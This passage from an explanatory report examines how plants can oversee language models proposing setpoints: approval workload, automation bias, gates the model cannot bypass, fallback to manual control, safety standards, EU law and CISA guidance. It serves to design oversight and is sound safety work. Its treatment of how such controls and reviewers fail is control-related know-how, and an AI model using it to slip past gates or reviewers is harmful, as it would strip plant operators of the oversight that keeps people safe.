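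This list is fairly explicit about competence and freedom to refuse, but not about time or independent information. The article does also require that people can oversee the system "effectively", which would be hard without time and independent information. Being aware of a bias does not remove it, and being able to reverse an output helps little once a reactor has passed its point of no return. The article's strictest rule, separate verification by two competent people, applies only to certain biometric identification systems.

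### Twenty-five seconds each

If a model proposes a new setpoint for each of 12 loops every five minutes, it makes 144 proposals an hour, and an operator who did nothing else would have 25 seconds to review each one.

Plants have long had a similar problem with alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives targets from the main alarm guides, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191. In normal operation, an operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor, and more than ten is a flood, which an operator can't manage effectively. Emerson, which sells control systems, cites the same guides for a long-term maximum of 12 alarms an hour. The model makes 144 proposals an hour, or 24 every ten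 minutes.

Checking a proposal should often take less time than answering an alarm, since the model has already suggested what to do. But if a proper check took two minutes, one person could do only 30 an hour, enough to cover two and a half loops that each produce 12 proposals an hour.

People who get too many requests tend to stop reading them. HPOG, a human-factors group for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Its operators had been getting 300 to 400 alarms a day and had routinely ignored them. The model in this example would send about 3,500 requests a day.

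A plant can reduce the operator's workload by letting the gate admit small, reversible changes without the operator's approval. If that covered 95 percent of proposals, the operator would have about seven left to review each hour, with about eight minutes for each. Most proposals would then be checked against fixed limits instead of by the operator.

### Eleven wrong rejections for each right one

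Even with enough time, an approver faces a problem of arithmetic. Suppose 1 proposal in 200 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the harmful ones but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 2,000 proposals:

| | Harmful | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |
| Rejected | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Approved | 1 | about 1,890 | about 1,891 |

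Only about 1 in 12 of the reviewer's rejections is correct. At 144 proposals an hour, the reviewer also lets a harmful one through roughly every 14 hours, which is a good reason to keep the gate after the review step.

The wrong rejections may do little harm. If the tank stays at 80 °C when 78 °C would have been fine, the plant wastes some steam, and eleven such losses are worth accepting to prevent one injury. During a fault, a wrong rejection can do much more harm, because keeping the old settings may be the worst choice.

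The reviewer also learns from these rejections that overruling the model is usually a mistake. A better model makes this worse. If only 1 proposal in 2,000 were harmful, a tenth as many harmful proposals would get through, but only about 1 rejection in 110 would be correct. A reviewer told to be stricter would catch more harmful proposals but also reject more good ones. Better information can help the reviewer do better on both. With the original model, if the reviewer still caught 90 percent of harmful proposals but wrongly rejected only 0.5 percent of good ones, almost half of the rejections would be correct.

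### How people treat a machine's advice

The 90 percent in this example may be too high. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people used a very reliable but imperfect aid. They missed 55 percent of the events that the aid failed to report, followed its wrong advice almost every time, and did worse than people without the aid.

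Other results are much less bleak. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public made an identification before receiving a recommendation. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9 percent of trials and rejected correct advice more often than that. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and the survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to check carefully.

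Plant operators are experts with a lot at stake, so the worst laboratory figures probably overstate the danger when a decision is unusual and important. But an operator approving the hundredth routine setpoint of a shift may have little more incentive to look closely than a paid volunteer in a study.

The design of the approval screen matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A screen that requires one click to approve but a form to reject would therefore encourage approval.

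According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations help when they make the advice easy to check, but can otherwise increase over-reliance. This is a particular concern with language models because they explain everything fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that the models advise on many subjects in the same voice, so users who have no procedure for checking advice on a subject have little way to judge it. Before a reactor starts up, the screen could show the model's recommendation only after the operator has recorded the state of the cooling system, but an operator could not do this 144 times an hour.

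### Experiments in a simulated control room

The European research project CISC tested AI support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups totalling 92 participants. The first group had basic screens, the second also had prioritised alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added an AI that detected faults and recommended steps. The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning and was not a language model.

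Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed on a methanol tank, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to manage the pump while a slow backup started. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and the participant had to keep it running for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

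With the AI, participants reacted and recovered faster in the first two cases, and the plant produced fewer alarms. In the third case, the only significant difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms. Prioritising the alarms did help in that case, as fewer people in the second group than in the first let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm. The analysis included only 21 to 23 people per group, so it may have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. Still, a plant that wants to help its operators in an emergency should probably improve its alarms before buying an AI.

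The evidence on whether participants still understood the plant is mixed. When CISC researchers questioned 48 participants during the scenarios, those with AI support scored lower on situational awareness, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. A questionnaire afterwards showed no significant difference, so participants may not have noticed any loss. But *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reported increased awareness in an analysis of 47 participants.

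*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) found smaller pupils among participants who had the AI, which suggests a lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. A lower load could mean that the AI made the work easier, or that people were thinking less about the plant.

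These analyses appear to share many participants, so they are not independent evidence. Most participants were chemical engineering students, and all three scenarios involved faults in the plant rather than deliberately wrong advice. The experiments therefore show how people use mostly good advice rather than how well they catch bad advice, which is an approver's main task.

Tests with language models have been smaller. For *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three staff members at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States rated an equipment assistant's answers to six prompts. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) includes a case study of GPT-4o's advice for running a reactor testbed. The model quoted readings accurately and flagged inconsistent ones, such as a negative flow. Neither study assessed whether operators made better decisions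 with the answers.

### Skills that fade

An operator who only approves setpoints gets little practice at choosing them. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites aviation research in which automation weakened operators' skills through disuse and left them to monitor passively, which people do poorly. It also describes a study in which students with access to generative AI did better on practice problems, but then scored 17 percent worse on an exam without it than students who had never used it. Those students were still learning, so the result applies more directly to new operators than to experienced ones.

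Operators' loss of skill matters most when they handle exceptions. If the model runs twelve loops for a year and then fails during an upset, the operator has to take over in the year's most difficult conditions without much recent practice. A plant can schedule periods of manual control when little can go wrong and rehearse difficult cases in a simulator. It should also measure how well operators perform without the model, because their results with it may hide the decline in skill.

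### How much credit an operator gets

Process engineers already quantify how much protection a human provides. In layer of protection analysis, they multiply how often a dangerous event starts by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. If a tank starts to overfill once in ten years and the operator fails to stop it 1 time in 10, it overflows about once in 100 years, so the operator reduces the risk tenfold.

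The credit comes with conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation if:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act;
- written criteria and instructions specify the response;
- the response does not depend on several people;
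- the operator can see whether the action is working.

If any of these is missing, the site has to calculate the failure probability or support it with its own data. Bridges and colleagues, who are safety consultants, also require training for everyone who might be on shift, and regular drills or another way to validate the response. The response must be independent of the other layers. An operator whose mistake started the event gets no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue or misunderstanding that caused the mistake may still be present.

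Britain's regulator, HSE, would also refuse the credit if the operator relied on the ordinary control system's sensor or had other demands on their time, according to Chambers (2016) in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. Company practice varies more. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies allowed no credit for alarms and others allowed up to a hundredfold risk reduction. Working conditions can also cancel the credit. The Process Improvement Institute (2010) warns that fatigue before a restart can raise error rates 10 or 20 times.

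These rules were written for responses to dangerous events, but they are also a useful test for approvals. Approval by an operator who has 25 seconds per proposal, no written criteria for refusing, and only the readings the model used would fail the test. A safety analysis should give that approval no credit, however conscientious the operator is.

### People are unpredictable too

People are non-deterministic too, as defenders of wider authority for models sometimes point out, and safety practice already allows for this. Bridges and colleagues note that many companies hesitate to count on operators because "humans are human", and reply that instruments also fail. The tenfold credit for an operator's response assumes a failure rate, as the credit for a valve or relay does. That rate applies to one defined response under stated conditions, and engineers add other layers when the credit is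 not enough.

A language model could in principle receive credit on the same terms. About 29 independent tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 10, subject to the usual limits of such tests. The model would also need its own source of information, and it could get no credit for catching its own bad proposals, just as an operator gets none for correcting their own error.

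But engineers can usually program a response that is narrow enough to test this way, so the objection is a good argument against relying on people alone but a weak one for replacing them with a model.

### When to use fixed logic and when to use a person

Fixed logic provides better oversight than human approval when engineers can write the rule beforehand and measure what it depends on, especially if decisions are fast or frequent. A gate can check a tank's level against its limit 144 times an hour without becoming less reliable. Asking an operator to repeat the check adds little and takes their attention away from things the gate can't check.

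People can respond to novel situations, for which nobody has written a rule, and can find information missing from the data. TechTarget's examples are an agent that recommends maintenance on a part someone has already replaced, and a machine that looks available in one system although someone has recorded a safety problem elsewhere. A technician can go to the machine and look. People also get novel situations wrong, as the operators at Texas City did, so they need an approved way to bring the plant to a safe state while they find out more.

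Some conflicts between aims do not need a person to decide when they arise, because someone has ranked the aims in advance, as with the selectors in the cow barn. Others need a fresh judgement, such as when a hospital urgently needs a medicine but the batch record shows a small, unexplained deviation. Either releasing or holding the batch could harm patients. A model can set out the evidence, but a qualified person has to make the decision and answer for it.

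Changes to the limits also need a person, because a gate enforces its limit whether or not the limit is right. Raising the storage tank's maximum level from 3.6 to 3.7 m affects every later proposal, so it needs far more care than approving a single proposal. An engineer should make the change away from the pressure of the shift, and a second engineer should check it. The model may help with the calculation but may not make the change.

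## What standards, law and official guidance require

An engineer who raises a limit or counts on an operator to respond in time may have to justify that decision to an assessor before the plant starts up, or to a court after an accident. Both would judge the decision largely by functional safety standards, whose main ideas predate language models.

### How engineers assure a safety function

The base standard is IEC 61508, which covers safety functions that depend on electrical or electronic equipment, including software. For the steam-heated tank, engineers might apply it as follows:

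1. They estimate that without protection the tank would overheat dangerously once every five years. The company will accept once in 1,000 years.
2. The shut-off function may therefore fail at most 5 times in every 1,000 times it is needed (1/1,000 ÷ 1/5 = 0.005). This makes it a SIL 2 function.
3. They calculate how often the hardware will fail to act. A hidden fault lasts, on average, for half the time between tests, so the probability of failure is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous faults × the time between tests ÷ 2. With 2 such faults per million hours and a test once a year, the result is 0.0088, which is too high. Testing every six months brings it down to 0.0044.
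4. For the software, they choose development techniques from tables graded by SIL. They also trace every safety requirement forward to the code and back to the hazard.
5. People who are independent of the design assess the result. After any later change, engineers work out what it affects and verify those parts again.

The calculation in step 3 covers random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and continue until someone changes the design or the procedures. If a language model misreads a certain combination of alarms, that failure is systematic, and neither a second copy of the model nor more frequent valve tests would help.

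Process plants mostly use IEC 61511, which adapts the same approach to safety instrumented systems. Machine builders can use IEC 62061, which also works with SILs, or ISO 13849, which grades functions by performance level from a to e. Level d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2. IEC (2026) published a consolidated edition of IEC 62061 in March. It includes requirements on the independence of the people who verify and validate software. ISO (2026) is revising the part of ISO 13849 on validation.

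### Three million hours without a failure

For a safety function needed at most once a year, such as an overfill cut-out, IEC 61508 limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For one that is needed more often or works continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Needed at most once a year: fails less than | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Needed more often: fails less than | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
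|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 10 | 30 | Once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 time in 100 | 300 | Once in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 | Once in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | 30,000 | Once in 100 million hours | 300 million |

The limits come from the standard, and the testing figures follow from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, engineers need a run so long that a system failing at rate r would survive it only 5 percent of the time:

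e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

For a continuous SIL 2 function, r is one in a million per hour, so T is about 3 million hours. That is about 342 years at one plant, or almost three and a half years at 100 plants running at once. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours, and if engineers corrected the model afterwards, they would have to restart the count. All the hours must come from one unchanged version, including the weights, prompt, settings and the software that runs the model.

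PLC safety software has seldom passed a test like this either, but engineers can rely mainly on analysing its logic. That option is not available for a language model, so they must rely entirely on testing.

Simulating the hours costs less than running them in a real plant. A model that decides every five minutes makes 36 million decisions in 3 million hours, which would cost $360,000 at one cent each. A large company could afford that, but the result would hold only if situations occurred about as often in the simulation as in the real plant, and in the same combinations. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes statistical evaluation of safety-related software as controversial, but also notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

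### What IEC 61508 advises on AI

The software part of the standard, IEC 61508-3, dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, it lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Engineers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they explain why during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

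The table entry reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so this advice concerns software that uses AI to correct faults while running. People often cite it as if it applied to all AI in safety functions, but it was not written with a language model that reads alarms in mind. The argument against such a model in a safety function rests much more on the standard's general requirements for a specification, verification and control of changes.

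The third edition of IEC's functional safety standard is close but not yet published. The catalogue entry for its new software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. The software part will have new requirements on regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change, and a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. The general part is on the same timetable and, according to IEC's list of changes, will clarify how the standard applies to AI.

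BSI, the British standards body, put out a draft of the general part for comment, which gives an idea of that clarification. The draft sorts software into three classes. The standard applies to class I, and to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft gives no way to apply the standard to class III.

A note in the same draft could mislead buyers because it allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A vendor could therefore sell a computer with a genuine SIL 2 rating and run a language model on it. The rating would cover the chance that the computer breaks down, but not that the model gives a wrong answer.

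The most relevant change for a model that writes controller code is a new annex on development tools. The annex is mandatory in IEC's 2025 draft and covers planning, classifying each tool by how engineers will use it, and user documentation. The company whose agents drafted safety requirements lacked this kind of material.

### Six usage levels and three classes

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished. The report's starting point is that a plant needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI. It then asks engineers to classify each use of AI in two ways, starting with its connection to the safety function:

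| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside that system but cannot decide automatically, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the system, and the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the system, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically |
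| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

The class depends on how well engineers can assure the technology's safety. They can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the report was published.

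At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for all three classes. At every other level, class II needs extra requirements and class III has no known route to acceptance. Levels A1 to C also require models to finish learning before they go into service, so a model that keeps training on a plant's data while it runs can qualify only at level D.

A neural network can belong to class II rather than class III. In one worked example, a network that processes a car's camera images is in class II at level A1, the most demanding level. Engineers can specify what the training images must cover, such as road types and weather, and have two people label each image independently. The fairly narrow task also supports the class II classification.

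A product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic may be class I while the network itself is class II or III. A vendor that claims class I should therefore state which component the claim covers.

### Five problems with verification

Clause 9.2 of the technical report explains why learned models are hard to verify. In terms of the steam-heated tank, the problems are:

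- **No specification written beforehand.** The choice of training data takes its place, so engineers cannot trace a wrong answer to a requirement that someone misstated or forgot.
- **Behaviour that cannot be separated.** Engineers might retrain a model so that it stops recommending steam above 90 °C. The same training may change how it responds to low pressure, so they have to test its response to every other hazard again.
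- **Limited test coverage.** With a PLC program, engineers can check that their tests have run every branch of the code. They can't measure coverage this way in a neural network, because its behaviour is not laid out in branches that correspond to the task.
- **Apparent unpredictability.** Even when the algorithm is deterministic, people often cannot predict what it will produce.
- **Drift.** If the plant switches to a thicker liquid or a stronger pump, a model that passed its tests last year may no longer suit the process.

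The report suggests that engineers can try to extract an understandable account of what the model does. If they succeed completely, they can treat the model as class I. Otherwise, they can examine how the developers built it. They check whether there is enough data, whether it covers every hazard in the safety analysis with reasonable variations of each, and whether the model's result stays stable when the input changes slightly.

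A plant that buys a general language model usually cannot examine the training data, but it can apply the same checks to its own test cases. Test cases for a cooling failure might vary the temperature, the order of the alarms and the wording of the shift log. The model should give the same diagnosis when only the wording changes.

### Where four uses of a language model belong

The classification has no entry for language models, so the placements below are inferred from its definitions, and an assessor might disagree. They apply to a general-purpose model, which most likely falls into class III because of the problems in clause 9.2.

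| Use | Likely level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to close the tank's emergency steam valve | A1 | No known way to show that it is safe enough |
| The model writes the PLC code for that shut-off function | B1 | Engineers have to assure the code itself with existing standards |
| The model proposes the tank's temperature setpoint | C | No known way to show that it is safe enough, unless a bound moves it to level D |
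| The model writes a monthly energy report from exported data | D | Existing safety concepts are sufficient |

The placement of the model that writes code is the most debatable. On a strict reading, a class III tool has no accepted route at level B1 either. But the code it produces is ordinary software that engineers can analyse line by line, and the report allows them to treat learned results as class I once they have verified them. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the code as a draft from an unknown programmer and verify it fully, as required for the SIL.

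A model that summarizes alarms may belong at level D if the operators already have a good alarm display and the safety analysis does not depend on the summary. But if the analysis counts on an operator to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, a summary that omits that alarm can keep the operator from responding in time. The model then belongs at least at level C, even though it is not connected to any valve.

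### More work for an unchanged safety system

Level C covers a danger that came up earlier with the overfill cut-out: a model can cause more accidents just by making a safety system act more often. The technical report's own example is AI that changes this frequency, which engineers call the demand rate:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the safety system fails

Suppose the tank's shut-off function, like that cut-out, is needed once every 10 years on average and fails 1 time in 100. If a language model chooses setpoints closer to the limit and the function is needed once every two years instead, accidents become five times as frequent, going from once in 1,000 years to once in 200.

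To restore the original risk, engineers would need a safety system that fails only once in every 500 demands. They might achieve this with more frequent tests or a second valve, and that cost belongs in the business case for the model. If demands rose above one a year, hourly failure limits would apply to the function, and the engineers would have to redo the analysis.

A plant would find it hard to notice the change from its accident record, or even from its shutdowns. At 0.5 demands a year, there is a 61 percent chance that the first year passes without one. By the calculation used for the testing burden, the plant would need six years without a demand to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.5. Near misses give faster evidence. Engineers can count how often the temperature comes within a few degrees of the cut-out and compare the count with the year before the model was introduced.

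For this calculation, IEC 61511 requires engineers to assume that dangerous failures of the ordinary control system cause demands at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they build that system to the safety standard. A vendor's claim that its model almost never proposes a bad setpoint cannot by itself justify a lower rate.

A model could also reduce the demand rate by helping operators correct problems early, and the report explicitly includes this possibility. The plant would still need evidence of the reduction before it relaxed anything else.

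The most practical way to move a setpoint model from level C to level D is a gate that the model cannot bypass, provided the gate keeps the plant far enough from the cut-out that the model does not make the cut-out act more often.

### The successor to the technical report

A technical report contains information and advice but no requirements. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as requirements to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's proposal, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, describes the second part as guidance, including some on how security threats can affect safety. The third part gives examples.

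A joint group of experts from the AI and functional safety committees is writing the series. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 refers class II software to the new specification. If that edition is published first, it may give companies a route for class II software before all the documents they need to follow it are available.

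The series will probably help first with narrow learned components, such as a camera that detects people near a robot. It will help with a general language model only if someone can show that the model belongs in class II for a particular task.

### European law on machines

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is law. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers who follow standards the EU has formally recognised under the regulation are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

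Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent body to examine safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. A machine with such a system built in also needs an independent examination, but only of that system.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A component that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. A model that the manufacturer trained and then froze is harder to classify. One could argue that it does not qualify because it no longer evolves, or that it does because training produced its behaviour and the same hazards remain. A cautious manufacturer would ask for an independent examination, because it could not legally sell the machine if it wrongly treated the model as not self-evolving.

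A language model that only proposes setpoints does not perform a safety function, so this rule would not normally cover it, but other requirements in the regulation might. A machine with self-evolving control logic and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. For software-based safety systems, manufacturers must enable the recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

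Under the rule on substantial modifications, a factory can also take on a machine manufacturer's legal duties. Suppose a company connects a language model to its packaging machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan. The company takes on those duties if the connection creates a new hazard that calls for new guards and changes to the safety controls. The rule covers digital changes as well as physical ones, so a software connection can be enough.

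### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including human oversight under Article 14, on high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it would have applied those duties from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses and from August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

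The amendments also stopped the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. Requirements for AI in machines are to come through the Machinery Regulation instead. This spares manufacturers two overlapping assessments, but it also means a machine builder cannot simply read Article 14 to find out what oversight its product needs.

The list of sensitive uses still matters to some plants because it includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors water pressure to protect a supply network could therefore be high-risk from December 2027. A model that chooses oven temperatures in a biscuit factory probably would not be, though the factory's owner still has the ordinary duty to keep workers safe.

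The Act's categories are therefore only a rough guide to physical danger. A model outside the high-risk rules could still overheat a reactor, so a company should not use the model's legal category as a substitute for a hazard analysis.

### What the security agencies advise

In guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

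In the guidance, "safety" always means functional safety. The sentence therefore rules out using a model to decide when to shut down a reactor, and arguably to decide whether operators may bypass an alarm. It does not rule out using a model to suggest a cheaper setpoint within safe limits.

The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing access to the plant's network. They advise one-way transfer for data that has to reach business networks. An attacker who takes over the AI system then has no direct path to the controllers.

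One-way transfer also prevents a model on the receiving end from writing setpoints, so a person has to relay its advice to the control room. A model that runs inside the plant, as in Rockwell's offline demonstration, avoids sending data out, but its permissions matter much more because it sits on the network that one-way transfer is meant to protect.

The agencies accept that some AI will influence control directly, but they advise limiting active control without a human in the loop and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say plants should set performance thresholds below which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI system when it fails, and include those failures in their existing safety procedures.

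For the tank, this could mean that the PLC returns to a fixed setpoint of 80 °C if the model stops responding or the gate blocks three proposals in a row. Engineers would have to confirm that 80 °C suits the current batch, and operators would have to practise running the tank without the model.

Under the guidance, buyers should obtain explicit details of a product's AI features, the ability to switch them off, and the vendor's promise to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The AI should also have its own identity in the plant's logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from an operator's. These terms would have answered several questions that the vendor announcements of late 2026 left open.

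Neither the guidance nor the technical report is legally binding. But Ladkin points out that courts treat even purely informative standards documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. After an accident, a company that had let a language model make a safety decision would have to explain why it had ignored such direct advice.

### Do the standards lag behind the technology?

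Existing standards lag behind the technology in important respects. The current edition of IEC 61508 is 16 years old, and its one entry on AI concerns a different use. The technical report's judgement on class III applied "at the time of publication", in 2024. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office IT rather than plants.

The existing framework also fits continuous control imperfectly. Ladkin argues that the technical report treats AI as an oracle that other software consults for a prediction, which does not describe adaptive controllers such as the neural networks NASA tested in aircraft. Language models raise a similar difficulty, though they are not among his examples. A model that sets targets every five minutes changes the plant, and so changes the readings it receives next. A test set of separate questions would have missed the drift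 in Rosenthal's distillation column, where each proposal looked harmless. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, its basic diagram of an AI system leaves out such feedback loops.

This delay could lead to injuries if outdated rules kept useful diagnostic tools from operators. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, a language model identified the true cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while a rule table did so in only 2. But the present rules allow a plant to install a model that diagnoses faults if its safety analysis does not count on the model to reduce risk and shows that bad advice would not raise it.

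The objection is much weaker when companies use it to argue for putting a model in charge of a safety function, because the need for evidence does not depend on the age of the standard. The number of failure-free hours required is three divided by the target hourly failure rate, and this is the same for a relay, a PLC program and a language model. Even a better model has to run that long without failure before anyone can know whether it meets the target.

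Rapid progress makes this evidence harder to collect. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, each version can run for only about 2,200 hours in one plant. Reaching 3 million hours before the next release would take nearly 1,400 identical plants running at once. A company could keep using one version for years instead, but it would give up the improvements that were the reason for trusting newer models.

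Standards committees could give engineers an accepted method for defining a narrow task for a language model, testing the model on it and deciding when an update requires new tests. Publishing such a method could move some uses from class III to class II. Until one exists, a company that wants to go beyond the standards has to produce the missing evidence itself and persuade an independent assessor that it is sufficient.
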